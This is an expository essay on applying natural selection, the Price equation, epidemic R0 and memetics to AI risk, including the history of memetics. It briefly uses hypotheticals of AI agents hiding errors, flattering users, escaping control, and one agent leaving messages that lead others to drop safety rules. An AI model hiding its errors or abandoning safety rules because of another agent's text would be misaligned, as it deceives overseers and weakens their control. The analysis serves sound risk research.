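# Evolutionary and epidemiological framings of AI risk: when they clarify and when they mislead

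## What an argument from selection or contagion has to show

Evolutionary and epidemiological framings of AI risk use concepts from biology to explain or predict harmful behaviour in AI systems. They treat these systems as a population. Many variants exist at once, people copy some of them more than others, and the systems exchange text with each other and with their users. One can therefore ask, as a biologist would about bacteria or deer, which variants will become common and what passes from one individual to the next.

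Three such arguments recur. The argument from selection rests on natural selection, in which a population changes because variants that differ in a heritable trait leave different numbers of copies or descendants. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied this to AI agents, which are models set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser. Agents that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans may persist better than the rest, and so come to predominate. The argument from parasitism concerns ideas and characters. For example, a chatbot might keep up a persona (a recognisable character) that leads its user to post the conversation online, where other chatbots read it and take on the same persona. The argument from contagion concerns behaviour. For example, one agent might leave a message that leads a second agent to drop a safety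 rule and leave a similar message for a third.

The individuals in these populations are unusual by biological standards. A model's responses depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training, and one set of weights can run in thousands of sessions at once. Each session is one run of an agent with its own working text. Two "infected" agents may therefore be sessions of the same model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an epidemic model of agent behaviour, treats sessions as the individuals because one session can misbehave while another session of the same model does not.

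Writers on AI also compare evolution with the training of a single model. In this analogy, evolution produced human brains, brains then learned far faster than evolution could change them, and civilisation followed quickly by evolutionary standards. Training might likewise produce something inside a model whose abilities suddenly outpace the training itself, which some writers call the sharp left turn. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied that the human jump had causes peculiar to evolution. A generation of animals learns through billions of steps, then dies and loses what it learned, while differences in reproduction shift the balance of inherited traits only slightly. This dispute is about what one training run produces, whereas the arguments from selection, parasitism and contagion are about what happens among many systems once copying or contact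 has begun. Those arguments therefore do not depend on the training analogy.

### Lewontin's conditions

Short summaries of what natural selection requires go back to Darwin's *Origin of Species*. Perhaps the most commonly cited is in *The Units of Selection* (1970), where the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. The first is variation, which means that individuals in a population differ in form, function or behaviour. The second is that these variants survive and reproduce at different rates, so they differ in fitness, the number of copies or descendants a variant leaves relative to others. The third is heredity, a correlation between parents and offspring in what each contributes to future generations. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while all three hold.

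That wording requires fitness itself to be heritable, which is too strong a condition. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) gives a counterexample. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation, and height is heritable, average height rises in the next, even if height then stops affecting reproduction. Later versions, including Lewontin's own, require only that the trait be heritable.

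The principles are very general. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and expressly allowed for the cultural kind. He also didn't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The principles apply even to molecules. In test-tube experiments that Lewontin reviewed, Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA strands multiply with the help of a copying enzyme, and miscopied strands that multiplied faster took over the mixture. In the presence of a chemical inhibitor, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original strand took 4.1 minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute. Because a trait's advantage can depend on the surroundings, anyone who calls a trait "fit" has to name the surroundings too.

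*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) states that "The conditions for natural selection apply to AIs". This is hard to dispute, since AI systems differ, new ones inherit code, data and instructions from old ones, and people drop some and multiply others. But many other things meet these conditions too, including bread recipes and spreadsheet templates, which no one expects to become a threat to their users. Meeting the conditions therefore doesn't establish what will happen to AI.

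According to Godfrey-Smith, AI can still belong to the class even though developers decide which systems to copy, because the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, where preference and choice are often among the causes of reproduction. But the forecast depends on who chooses. Breeders who want docile dogs tend to get them. If developers copy the systems that obey them, selection will spread obedience, and anyone who predicts that it will spread selfishness has to show where developers lose control of the choice or what they overlook when they make it.

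Selection can also favour a trait at one level and act against it at another. Lewontin described a red mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which abnormal particles multiply at the expense of normal ones inside the cell, but a mould that contains only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, an AI trait could help one product displace another inside a company and still ruin the company. Lewontin found a great deal of theory about selection at levels other than the individual organism but almost no direct verification, and he thought it remarkable that biologists accepted the idea so widely.

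### What the Price equation adds

Getting from the conditions to a forecast takes numbers, both for reproduction and for inheritance. George Price worked out around 1970 how to put the two in one line. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The symbols mean the following.

- z is the value of the trait in a given variant. For a trait that is either present or absent, z is 1 or 0.
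- z̄ is the average of z across the population. For a present-or-absent trait it is simply the share of carriers. Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round of copying to the next.
- w is the number of copies a variant leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Dividing by w̄ turns a count of copies into fitness relative to others.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z: the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies.
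- Δz, without the bar, is the average value of the trait among a variant's copies minus the variant's own value. It is zero when copying is faithful.
- E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz over the whole population, so that variants with many copies weigh more.

The covariance term measures selection. The other term measures what happens to the trait in transmission.

Suppose half the AI configurations in a population have some trait, such as a habit of hiding errors, so z̄ is 0.5. A configuration here is a model together with its instructions and tools. In each round, configurations with the trait leave 1.2 copies on average and the rest leave 0.8, so w̄ starts at 1.0. The average of w times z is half of 1.2, or 0.6. Subtracting w̄ times z̄, which is 0.5, gives a covariance of 0.10. If every copy keeps the trait of its original, the transmission term is zero, and the share with the trait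 rises from 50% to 60% in the first round.

Suppose developers retrain the copies and remove the habit from a quarter of the carriers' copies. Δz is then −0.25 for carriers and 0 for the rest, so E(w Δz) is 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.25) = −0.15. Selection still contributes +0.10, so the total is −0.05 and the share of carriers falls to 45%. The share would stay constant at a removal rate of one sixth, because 0.5 × 1.2 × 1/6 = 0.10.

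In both versions of the story, carriers leave 50% more copies than their rivals and Lewontin's conditions hold. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Brandon that makes the same point with wealth as the trait. Twelve individuals differ in wealth, the richer ones have more offspring, and wealth is strongly heritable (the slope of offspring wealth on parental wealth is 0.74). But children also tend to end up a little poorer than their parents, so the next generation has exactly the same distribution of wealth as the last.

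People who apply the equation often keep the covariance term and drop the transmission term, a practice that Frank notes has drawn widespread criticism. This omission is easy to make in discussions of AI, where the case for worry usually concerns which systems get more use. The transmission term covers everything else, such as retraining, safety patches, rewritten instructions, and the replacement of a whole model by its successor. Developers do this work every day, and by the numbers above, a moderate amount of it can outweigh a large advantage in copying.

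The result of one round is not enough to forecast the longer run, but if the copying rates and the removal rate stay constant, we can calculate it with ordinary arithmetic.

| Carriers' copies that lose the trait | Share of carriers after one round | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| One tenth | 54% | 70% |
| One sixth | 50% | 50% |
| One quarter | 45% | 25% |
| One third | 40% | 0% |

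At a removal rate of one quarter, the habit declines from 50% of the population to 25% and then holds steady. Each carrier leaves 0.9 copies that still have the habit. The population's average number of copies falls towards 0.8 as carriers become rarer. When their share reaches 25%, the average is also 0.9, so the decline stops. A developer who saw the share fall from 50% to 45% would be wrong to expect it to fall to zero.

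The last column depends on constant rates, which the Price equation does not supply. The equation relates two populations, one before a change and one after, and Frank agrees that it lacks the information to follow change through many rounds. Among its critics, Nowak and Highfield, whom Frank quotes, regard it as a tautology that fools people into thinking they have built a model, and van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one goal more than the opponent. Frank replies that he was the first to call it a "tautology", and that he meant an exact equivalence between two ways of writing the same change, which can be useful for the same reason as any good rearrangement.

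An argument about AI risk hardly needs to settle the dispute, because both sides accept that the equation is true of every change. Once a trait has spread, one can always count the copies and calculate a fitness for it. A claim about selection becomes a prediction only when someone commits to values of w and Δz, or at least to their signs and rough sizes, before the outcome is known.

A trait may also covary positively with reproduction without causing it. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two ways this can happen: carriers may leave more offspring by accident, or the trait may occur alongside another trait that causes the difference. Suppose that a model wins most of the market because it is cheap, and that it also happens to flatter its users. Flattery then spreads and covaries with copying, but the low price is the cause. Godfrey-Smith therefore requires that differences in the trait be part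 of the cause of the differences in reproduction. He admits that this requirement is coarse and that the causal facts may be hard to establish, but no statistical formula he considers can replace it. For AI, this means that a count of flattering models is weak evidence for selection on flattery until someone has compared flattering and unflattering models at the same price.

### Why adaptations need accurate copying

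The trait has been simple so far, but the alarming predictions concern complicated traits, such as a strategy for escaping control built up through many small improvements. For these, accurate copying is critical. Manfred Eigen found the reason in 1971 while studying the evolution of long genomes. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain it with two types. The fitter type leaves w₁ copies, of which errors spoil a fraction μ₁. The less fit type leaves w₂ copies and loses a fraction μ₂. The fitter type can maintain itself only while w₁(1 − μ₁) is greater than w₂(1 − μ₂), and the error threshold is the point where the two are equal. If w₁ is 1.2, w₂ is 0.8 and μ₂ is zero, the threshold is an error rate of one third, as in the last line of the table. Above that rate, the population persists but the fitter type disappears. A more complex strategy reaches the threshold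 at a lower error rate per part, because each added part is another chance of error. If a strategy leaves 1.2 copies to its rivals' 0.8 but works only when all its parts survive, and each part survives copying 99% of the time, selection can maintain at most 40 parts. At 99.9%, the limit is about 405. The review article *Hypercycle* gives the corresponding rule for living things, which is that the size of a genome is roughly the inverse of the error rate per site.

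Selection itself needs much less accuracy than this. Godfrey-Smith points out that offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents' generation. For the same reason, he rejects the view that selection requires replicators, things whose structure is copied and influences how often it is copied. Selection can therefore make a crude trait more common even when copying is too sloppy for cunning to accumulate slowly. A computer copies a file of weights exactly, but it is less clear whether a persona that one chatbot describes and another acts out is copied or rebuilt each time. Researchers who study culture had already struggled with this question.

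Bull and colleagues add that if errors sometimes recreate the fitter type, it never disappears entirely, however high the error rate. By analogy, a training method that keeps producing a bad habit afresh will keep it in circulation even without inheritance.

### When an outbreak grows and when it dies out

People have long compared ideas they dislike to diseases. In a letter to the emperor Trajan in 110, Pliny the Younger called Christianity a contagious superstition. In the strict sense, contagion means that one individual's state causes another to enter the same state through contact. Epidemiologists summarise its strength with the basic reproduction number, R0. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) defines R0 as the average number of new cases that a single case causes in a population where everyone else is susceptible.

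If R0 is below 1, every outbreak dies out. The first case causes R0 further cases on average, those cause R0 × R0, and so on, so the average outbreak has 1/(1 − R0) cases, including the first. That is 1.1 cases at an R0 of 0.1, 2 at 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. Real diseases behave like this. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* refers to "stuttering chains" of infection and lists monkeypox, Nipah virus and H5N1 bird flu among the examples. So if one compromised agent leads to a cluster of ten, the behaviour has spread, but the cluster doesn't prove that it could keep spreading indefinitely, because an infection with an R0 of 0.9 also averages ten cases per outbreak and always dies out.

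An R0 above 1 makes a lasting epidemic possible but doesn't guarantee it, since the first few cases may by chance infect nobody. According to Arinaminpathy and McLean, the probability of early extinction is 1/R0 raised to the power of the number of initial cases. With an R0 of 2, half of introductions die out early if they start from one case, and about 3% do if they start from five. One failed laboratory demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a lasting epidemic can't happen.

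A long record of failed outbreaks does not guarantee safety if the infection can change. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a pathogen that needed several mutations before it could spread well among people, with almost no benefit from the early ones. In one series it entered the human population 6,173 times before it took off, and only 0.16% of the outbreaks exceeded two cases. In a variant where each mutation helped a little, large outbreaks that died out on their own gave some warning. An argument from contagion that relies on this kind of change is also an argument from selection, because the thing that spreads has to vary and pass on its variations.

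The R0 of a behaviour depends on the setting in which agents interact. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, warn against treating R0 as a fixed property even for viruses. It depends on how people behave and on their environment, and researchers mostly infer it from models whose assumptions affect the answer. An R0 from an experiment in which every agent reads every other agent's messages may be quite different from the R0 of the same behaviour when agents can read only a supervisor's messages.

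### Likeness without transmission

All this assumes that something has passed from one individual to another, which is often the hardest thing to establish. Suppose that ten agents in one system begin to cheat on the same afternoon. Contagion would produce this, but so would a flaw in the model that all ten share, or a task that rewards cheating. The last two are common causes, which make individuals behave alike without transmission. Social scientists have argued for decades about the same ambiguity among people.

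*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) opens with the question parents ask their children: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian may jump after Joey because Joey's example inspired him. But perhaps they became friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and people who love roller coasters also jump off bridges. Or perhaps both were on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it was collapsing and jumping was safer than staying. Restraining Joey helps keep Ian on the bridge only if Joey's example is the cause.

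Similar people tend to form ties, a tendency called homophily. Shalizi and Thomas prove that observation alone cannot separate homophily from contagion when the similarity lies in hidden traits. Suppose Ian and Joey are friends. Joey's past behaviour is a clue to Joey's hidden traits, which are a clue to Ian's because similar people become friends. Ian's traits affect what Ian does next, so Joey's past behaviour predicts Ian's future behaviour whether or not Joey has any influence. Adjusting for Ian's own past behaviour does not remove the problem, and neither does assuming that all the relationships between the variables are linear.

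Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, whose 2007 study reported that obesity spreads between friends, tried to get round this by looking at one-sided friendships, in which, say, Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian. Influence should then run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a new fast-food restaurant would affect both alike, so an asymmetry in the data seems to indicate influence. Shalizi and Thomas tested this reasoning on a simulated network of 400 people in which a hidden trait shaped both friendships and behaviour, and nobody influenced anybody. Across 5,000 runs, the asymmetry pointed in the direction of the supposed influence about 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased test.

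Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, applied the standard methods to traits that friends cannot plausibly catch from each other. Their data covered between 4,300 and 5,400 American adolescents who had each named a friend in the same survey. A friend's acne appeared to raise the odds of having acne by a factor of 1.62, and a friend's headaches appeared to raise the odds of headaches by a factor of 1.47. Each extra inch of a friend's height appeared to add about a fifth of an inch to a person's own. After adjustment for shared surroundings, all three effects shrank and none was statistically significant. The acne and headache results were uncertain even before adjustment, since their 95% confidence intervals (0.91 to 2.89 and 0.93 to 2.33) include 1, which means no effect. The height result is stronger evidence that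 the methods can produce false signs of contagion, because its interval before adjustment (0.15 to 0.26) excludes zero and a friend's height cannot make a person taller.

Christakis did not accept that this undid the work on obesity. In an email reported in Yale Daily News' *Are your friends making you fat?* (2009), he agreed that similarity and shared surroundings produce clusters, as influence does, but argued that his analysis had accounted for them. That may be so, but it is hard to show. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes both problems as nearly ubiquitous. It illustrates the problem of similarity with two students who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then both change weight. To rule this out, a researcher would have to have thought to record injuries.

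Contagion can also be mistaken for a common cause. In a second simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave each person one of two fixed social types and a random initial choice between two options. People mostly had ties to others of their own type, and they copied their neighbours' choices. After 3,000 updates, choices were associated with type, even though type had no effect on taste. At other points in the process, the association reversed. So anyone who attributes a cluster of misbehaving agents to their shared model, rather than to contagion, also needs evidence.

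When AI agents misbehave in similar ways, the common cause is often easy to see. A company that runs a hundred agents will usually give them the same model and nearly the same instructions, which makes them more alike than any group of human friends. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* acknowledges that shared prompts and common model versions can cluster failures. But researchers can run experiments on AI agents that they can't run on human friends. They can make one agent misbehave and see what another does, as many times as they like. They can block the channel between two agents, or replace an alarming message with a dull one of the same length. They can also run the same model on the same task with no contact between agents, and if the isolated agents misbehave just as often, contagion has not increased the misbehavior.

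### Four questions for each case

A claim that selection, parasitism or contagion is at work in AI should be able to answer four questions.

1. Are the conditions met? For selection this means variation, heredity and a trait that itself causes some of the difference in copying. Contagion needs a path between individuals and a recipient whose state changes because of what arrives by that path. A parasitic persona has to meet both sets of conditions, since it must pass between hosts and also influence how often it is passed on.
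2. What does the framing predict? "Selfish systems will spread" is a beginning. A usable prediction says in which surroundings, against how much retraining or correction, and whether the spread should continue or stall.
3. What would refute it? If a trait's success counts as proof of its fitness and its failure as proof that something fitter came along, no observation can count against the claim.
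4. Does a common cause explain as much? The comparison to look for is a group with the same model and the same task but without the copying or the contact.

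## The rise and decline of memetics

In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins (1976) proposed that culture has a counterpart of the gene, which he named the meme. Memes are units of culture, such as tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. He wrote that they spread from brain to brain through imitation, in a broad sense of the word, as genes spread from body to body in sperm and eggs. Over the next three decades, a number of scholars tried to build a science called memetics on this idea. Its only journal closed in 2005.

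### From a teaching example to a journal

The anthropologist Robert Aunger explains in *What's the matter with memes?* that Dawkins wanted a second example of a replicator, to show that Darwinian evolution does not depend on genes. A successful replicator of any kind should be copied accurately, produce many copies, and last long enough to do so. Dawkins also asked why belief in God had lasted, and answered that it has great psychological appeal, meaning that this appeal helps the belief spread, whatever it does for believers' genes.

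*Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja, 2020) traces how the example became a research programme. The idea took about a decade to become famous, helped by Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who reprinted Dawkins's argument in a popular anthology. Dennett later argued that a human person comes into being when memes restructure a brain. The psychologist Susan Blackmore went further in *The Meme Machine* (1999). On her account, early memes helped their carriers, so good imitators had more children and brains grew. Once brains were good at imitation, memes could spread whether or not they helped anyone. Blackmore thought this could explain biologically puzzling phenomena, such as religions that leave their followers with fewer descendants.

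The *Journal of Memetics* opened in 1997, and the word "memetic" soon spread widely. Aunger reports that a web search for it found 5,000 pages in 1998 and over 168,000 seven years later, while results for "culturgen", a rival term, rose from 20 to 537. But the journal received too few good submissions to continue. In its last issue, Bruce Edmonds, one of the editors, published an article on "the revealed poverty of the gene-meme analogy". *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) recounts that he separated a broad approach to memetics from a narrow one. The broad approach covers evolutionary models of culture in general, and Edmonds saw that work continuing under other names. The narrow approach relies on a close analogy between memes and genes, and he thought this analogy had failed to produce substantive results.

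### What to count, and what counts as success

Comparing the fitness of two memes requires counting copies of each, but memeticists never agreed on what to count. Chvaja describes two camps. One held that memes are in people's heads. Aunger, when he was still a memeticist, identified them with the readiness of certain neurons to fire. Aaron Lynch called a memory a meme only if it derived from someone else's memory, so a person acquires a meme by hearing about an earthquake on the evening news but not by feeling it. The other camp held that memes are things outside the head, such as pots, knives, written words and songs. Derek Gatherer preferred this view partly because one can count objects. Blackmore declined to choose. She argued that a meme is whatever people pass on by imitation, and that Darwin had not known what genes were either.

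Her reply is fair but incomplete. Researchers in the rival field of gene-culture coevolution, which studies how genes and culture affect each other, also declined to say what a cultural trait is made of. They picked traits they could observe, such as a farming practice, and looked at who had them. The lack of a unit is a bigger problem for memetics, because its claims are about numbers of copies. Suppose a million people play the same recording of a song and ten people can sing it. Depending on the definition, the song has a million copies, ten, or perhaps one.

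A worse problem is that memetic explanations can be circular. One such explanation is that belief in God has spread because it has great psychological appeal. If the only evidence that it appeals more than forgotten beliefs is that it has spread, then calling it "fit" just means that it has spread. Memeticists saw this danger. In *The Selfish Meme*, Kate Distin (2005) wrote that the biggest risk to her own hypothesis was that it would collapse into the trivial claim that some ideas survive and others disappear.

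Biologists avoid this problem by measuring an advantage separately from its result. They can check how well a moth's colour matches the bark before they count which moths the birds have eaten. Researchers can do the same for culture. In 2002 Shaun Nichols looked at old rules of etiquette and found that most of those against disgusting behaviour had survived, while most of the others had not. People can judge whether spitting at the table is disgusting without knowing which rules lasted, so the result could have been the opposite.

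### Copying and rebuilding

Complex adaptations also need fairly accurate copying, as the error threshold shows, and the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that human communication is accurate enough. *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)* (Gil-White, 2005) quotes a 1996 passage in which Sperber put the typical error rate for genes at about one in a million copies and argued that people, by contrast, transform an idea almost every time they pass it on. In *The Trouble with Memes*, Atran (2001) agreed that accurate transmission is the exception in culture.

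Aunger explains why one should expect this. Listeners have to infer what a speaker means because the words alone rarely make it clear, and someone who says "I love your hairdo" may mean the opposite. Speakers usually want to influence other people and have little interest in reproducing their own thoughts in another head. Two people carrying a piano upstairs shout to each other, but neither needs to learn what the other knows. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, similarly argues that much of culture travels through argument and through decisions about whom to trust, and that faithful reproduction may not be the function of either.

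Yet many stories and customs stay recognisable for centuries. Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argued that this stability needs explaining and is not itself proof that people copy them well. Versions of something can be very similar and linked in a chain of causes without being inherited. He set three requirements for B to be a real copy of A.

1. A must be a cause of B, together with background conditions.
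2. B must resemble A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B must get the information that makes B resemble A from A itself.

The third requirement rules out some cases that meet the first two. Suppose a guest at a party sings "Happy Birthday" and gets one note wrong. A man in the next room hears her and starts to sing it too, with the right note. Her singing caused his, and the two performances are nearly identical, so the first two requirements hold. The third does not, because she only reminded him of a song he already knew, and the tune came from his own memory. Now suppose she sings a song he has never heard, in a language he does not speak, and again gets a note wrong. If he sings it back, he is copying her in Sperber's sense, because he has only her performance to go on, and he will probably repeat her mistake.

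If twenty people pass "Happy Birthday" along a chain, it will come out nearly perfect because almost all of them will sing it from memory instead of copying the person before. An unfamiliar song will probably come out garbled, even though everyone tries to copy it. A close resemblance between the first and last versions of something can therefore be a sign that people are rebuilding it from what they already know.

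People tend to rebuild a cultural item towards the same few forms, whatever version they received, which Sperber and his colleagues call cultural attraction. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, which Sperber co-wrote, calls those forms attractors and explains that they arise because people in a population often reconstruct things in the same ways. *What are cultural attractors?* adds that motives and physical surroundings can also lead people towards the same form. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) uses a computer model of interacting individuals to argue that such convergent changes can produce and maintain a culture without any copying or selection.

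The blog post *Daniel Dennett* (2013), which defends memetics against this objection, accepts Sperber's three requirements as a reasonable definition of copying. But it points out that DNA copying has systematic distortions too, which geneticists treat as a kind of mutation, and that memeticists can do the same. This classification is correct, since all such changes belong to the transmission term in the Price equation. However, if nearly every copy changes, and always towards the same form, those changes explain where the population ends up much more than selection does.

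### Selection without exact copies

That conclusion changes if people can end up at any of several forms of an idea. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson had been building mathematical models of cultural evolution since the 1970s, and Joseph Henrich later joined them. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002), Henrich and Boyd accepted the critics' premises that ideas vary continuously, that people copy them badly, and that strong attractors act on every version. They showed that selection could still determine the outcome.

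One of their examples concerns beliefs about the Moon. Each person's belief has a value x between 0 and 1. At 0, the Moon is a conscious being with moods and goals. At 1, it is a big rock. Beliefs in between are possible, such as that the Moon is conscious only on Tuesdays and Thursdays, but people find them hard to hold in mind. In each round, everyone observes someone else and infers what that person believes. If the observed value is below a dividing line m, the learner infers a value closer to 0, and if it is above m, a value closer to 1. People also slightly prefer to learn from those with higher values of x, perhaps because they are more successful, so a person's chance of attracting a learner is proportional to 1 + sx, where s is small.

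In the simulation that Henrich and Boyd ran, m was 0.6, s was 0.05, and each inference covered half the distance to the attractor. A learner who observes a belief of 0.4 therefore ends up at 0.2, and the next learner in line ends up at 0.1. Within a few rounds almost everyone is close to 0 or 1. From then on the attractors keep copying accurate in practice, since learners who observe a 0 arrive at 0 and those who observe a 1 arrive at 1. Only the weak preference for higher values still changes anything. If p is the share of people at 1, then in each round

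Δp = p(w̄₁ − w̄) / w̄

Here w̄₁ is the average rate at which people at 1 attract learners, and w̄ is the average for the whole population. This is the standard equation for competing replicators. If 40% of the population starts at 1, that share rises by only about 1.2 percentage points in the first round but, ignoring chance, reaches about 90% after 53 rounds.

So strong attractors, which Sperber had used as an argument against replicators, can produce something that behaves just like them. This requires at least two attractors, because with only one, everybody converges on the same belief and there is no variation to select from. Even with several attractors, selection in this model only picks among forms that people's minds already supply, and doesn't build new, complicated ideas.

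Their second model shows that a population can copy accurately even when individuals copy poorly. This can happen when learners consult several people. Suppose a habit has two versions and an observer misreads any one person 20% of the time. An observer who watches seven people with the same version, and adopts whichever version appears most often, makes a mistake only about 3% of the time.

Gil-White used the example of a tennis serve to argue that selection can work without replication. He accepted that every copy of a cultural item contains an error, but argued that whether selection works depends on how large the errors are and how strongly they lean in one direction. If everyone in a club imitates the best server, most of them will serve worse than she does, but a few may by luck serve slightly better, and next year everyone imitates them. The club improves even though nobody reproduces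 a serve exactly. In a small club, or with a very difficult stroke, lucky improvements may be too rare for this to work. The third model in Henrich and Boyd's paper gives conditions under which improvements accumulate despite incomplete copying.

The low-fidelity objection therefore fails as a general argument against selection on culture. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* likewise concludes that such objections succeed only if natural selection requires gene-like replication, which Godfrey-Smith and others deny. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) disputes this reply, arguing that a population can follow the replicator equation without undergoing natural selection. Even if the reply is right, it does little to support memetics in the narrow sense, because it shows that the close analogy to genes is unnecessary.

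Researchers have to measure case by case how much of a tradition is copied and how much is reconstructed. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* treats copying and reconstruction as ends of a continuum. Baby names are near the copying end, since parents usually copy a name unchanged and their preferences determine which names become common. The story of Cinderella is near the reconstruction end, because each teller rebuilds it.

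### Edmonds's three challenges

Three years before the journal closed, Edmonds (2002) warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* that the field would fade away unless it produced usable results. He described himself as a "memetic agnostic" and set his colleagues three tasks.

One of the things Edmonds asked of memetics was a conclusive case study. It had to concern something physical, outside the mind, that people had copied accurately many times. The lineages had to be long enough for adaptation, and the successful variants had to have identifiable advantages. The numbers also had to agree with population genetics, including the Price equation. Edmonds recommended modest subjects such as nursery rhymes or legal phrases. Lawyers copy word for word a phrase that has succeeded in court, because any change might invite a new interpretation.

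Edmonds also wanted a theory of when to treat an idea as a meme, one that could be applied using obtainable evidence and could turn out to be wrong. He observed that he might learn that the number 192 bus from Stockport goes to central Manchester, and might tell somebody else. Such chains are short, because people who need to be sure will check the timetable, and the information spreads because it is true and useful to passengers. A nursery rhyme may spread for a different reason. Almost any monotonous verse will send a child to sleep, so one rhyme may outlast another because it is easier to remember.

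The remaining task was to build a computer simulation in which believable individuals, busy with their own interests, begin to imitate one another without being programmed to, until cultural evolution emerges. Edmonds compared this to showing how life could emerge from chemicals.

Memetics does not seem to have met any of these challenges. The nearest thing to a case study was research on birdsong, in which biologists tracked how often birds in an area sang particular elements. Aunger called this the "sole, limited exception" to the lack of empirical work. Henrich and Boyd's first model meets part of the challenge about theory, because it specifies when ideas can be treated as discrete replicators. But it does not specify when ideas spread for reasons other than their value to the people who hold them, which was the distinction Edmonds wanted. Blackmore, however, maintained in *Why is there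 still no science of memes?* that robotics, neuroscience and animal behaviour had confirmed several key predictions of memetics, but she conceded that there was no thriving science of it.

### Ideas that harm the people who hold them

The strongest case for keeping the meme's-eye view concerns harmful beliefs. Scholars who study a strange belief usually ask what its holders gain from it, or treat it as a mistake. In 2018, Maarten Boudry and Steije Hofhuis used the term "mind parasites" to argue that a system of beliefs may also gradually acquire features that help it spread, as if designed to do so, while it harms the people who hold it. Someone who looks only for benefits to people will miss those features. A few good examples would be enough to support this argument, because it does not require all culture to work this way.

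Their main example was the European witch persecutions. Blackmore (2018) uses the same example in *Gene and Meme* and cites an estimate of forty to fifty thousand executions. Historians have long wondered why the trials continued and spread despite the suffering they caused, and have suggested causes such as a changing climate, poverty and religious fear. The meme's-eye view focuses on the beliefs themselves. Many people thought that witches met in groups, so a court with one suspect expected to find more. Torture produced names, and each name could lead to another trial and confession, which seemed to confirm the danger. Anyone who expressed doubt risked suspicion. A version of the belief with these features would generate more trials, and probably more believers, than a version in which witches worked alone.

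Unlike much of memetics, this hypothesis could be shown to be false. If it is right, trials should have multiplied faster where courts believed in gatherings of witches and pressed suspects for accomplices, and these practices should have displaced milder ones. Courts must also have learned the practices from earlier trials or from books. If they arrived at them independently under similar pressures, those pressures are a better explanation. Some people may also have gained from the persecutions, such as accusers who wanted to be rid of a neighbour.

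Gil-White, who rejected the selfish meme as a general account of culture, accepted that it fits some specialised kinds of meme. The chain letter is perhaps the clearest example. Its text includes an instruction to send it on, people copy it closely, and most of them gain nothing by doing so.

### What the successor fields measured

Gene-culture coevolution began in the 1970s, as memetics did, and many evolutionary scientists now accept it. Chvaja attributes the difference in acceptance to how the two groups of researchers spent their time. Memeticists believed that evolution needs replicators, so they set out to find the cultural replicator, much as Watson and Crick had found the structure of DNA. But genetics had decades of results from breeding experiments before anyone knew what genes were made of, and memetics had nothing comparable. Gene-culture theorists started with small mathematical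 models of when learning from others is beneficial, and psychologists and anthropologists could test the models' predictions.

In one experiment that Chvaja describes, participants who could see how well others were doing copied the most successful ones. When the others were equally successful on average, participants copied the more common strategy. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used data from Papua New Guinea to estimate how often groups with distinct cultures die out, and calculated that selection among such groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to have an effect. Researchers who compared populations around the world found that the gene that lets adults digest milk is more common where people took up cattle farming earlier.

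Blackmore's theory of brain size is also about culture acting on genes, but it is much harder to test than the milk hypothesis, for which researchers at least know where to look for evidence. Chvaja objects that if memes can spread whether or not they help their carriers, it is unclear in which environments they should have favoured bigger brains.

Chvaja measures a theory's success by the number of scientists who work with it, and he notes that this does not show which theory is better. Memetics and conventional cultural evolution theory may not even be rivals. In 2019 Blackmore asked on her website whether they were the same, and wrote that if so, "I might as well give up on memetics".

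### Memes in machines

Blackmore has also extended her theory to technology. She counts genes as the first replicator and memes as the second, and suggests that machines may now carry a third, which she calls technological memes or "tremes". Machines, instead of people, copy, vary and select tremes. Someone who forwards a joke by email still chooses the joke, but when one program writes many versions of an advertisement and another selects which to show again, the whole cycle can run without a person. Blackmore holds that evolution inevitably follows wherever something copies information with variation and selection, but, as with Lewontin's conditions, this alone does not predict which tremes will become common.

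Anyone who claims that a phrase or persona is spreading among AI systems as a meme has to specify what counts as a copy. Aunger discusses a machine that reads a stretch of DNA and prints its sequence on paper, from which a second machine rebuilds the DNA. The paper carries the information, but it cannot do anything that a gene does. Similarly, a transcript of a chatbot playing a character does nothing until a model reads it. The number of transcripts online is therefore a poor guide to how many chatbots play the character.

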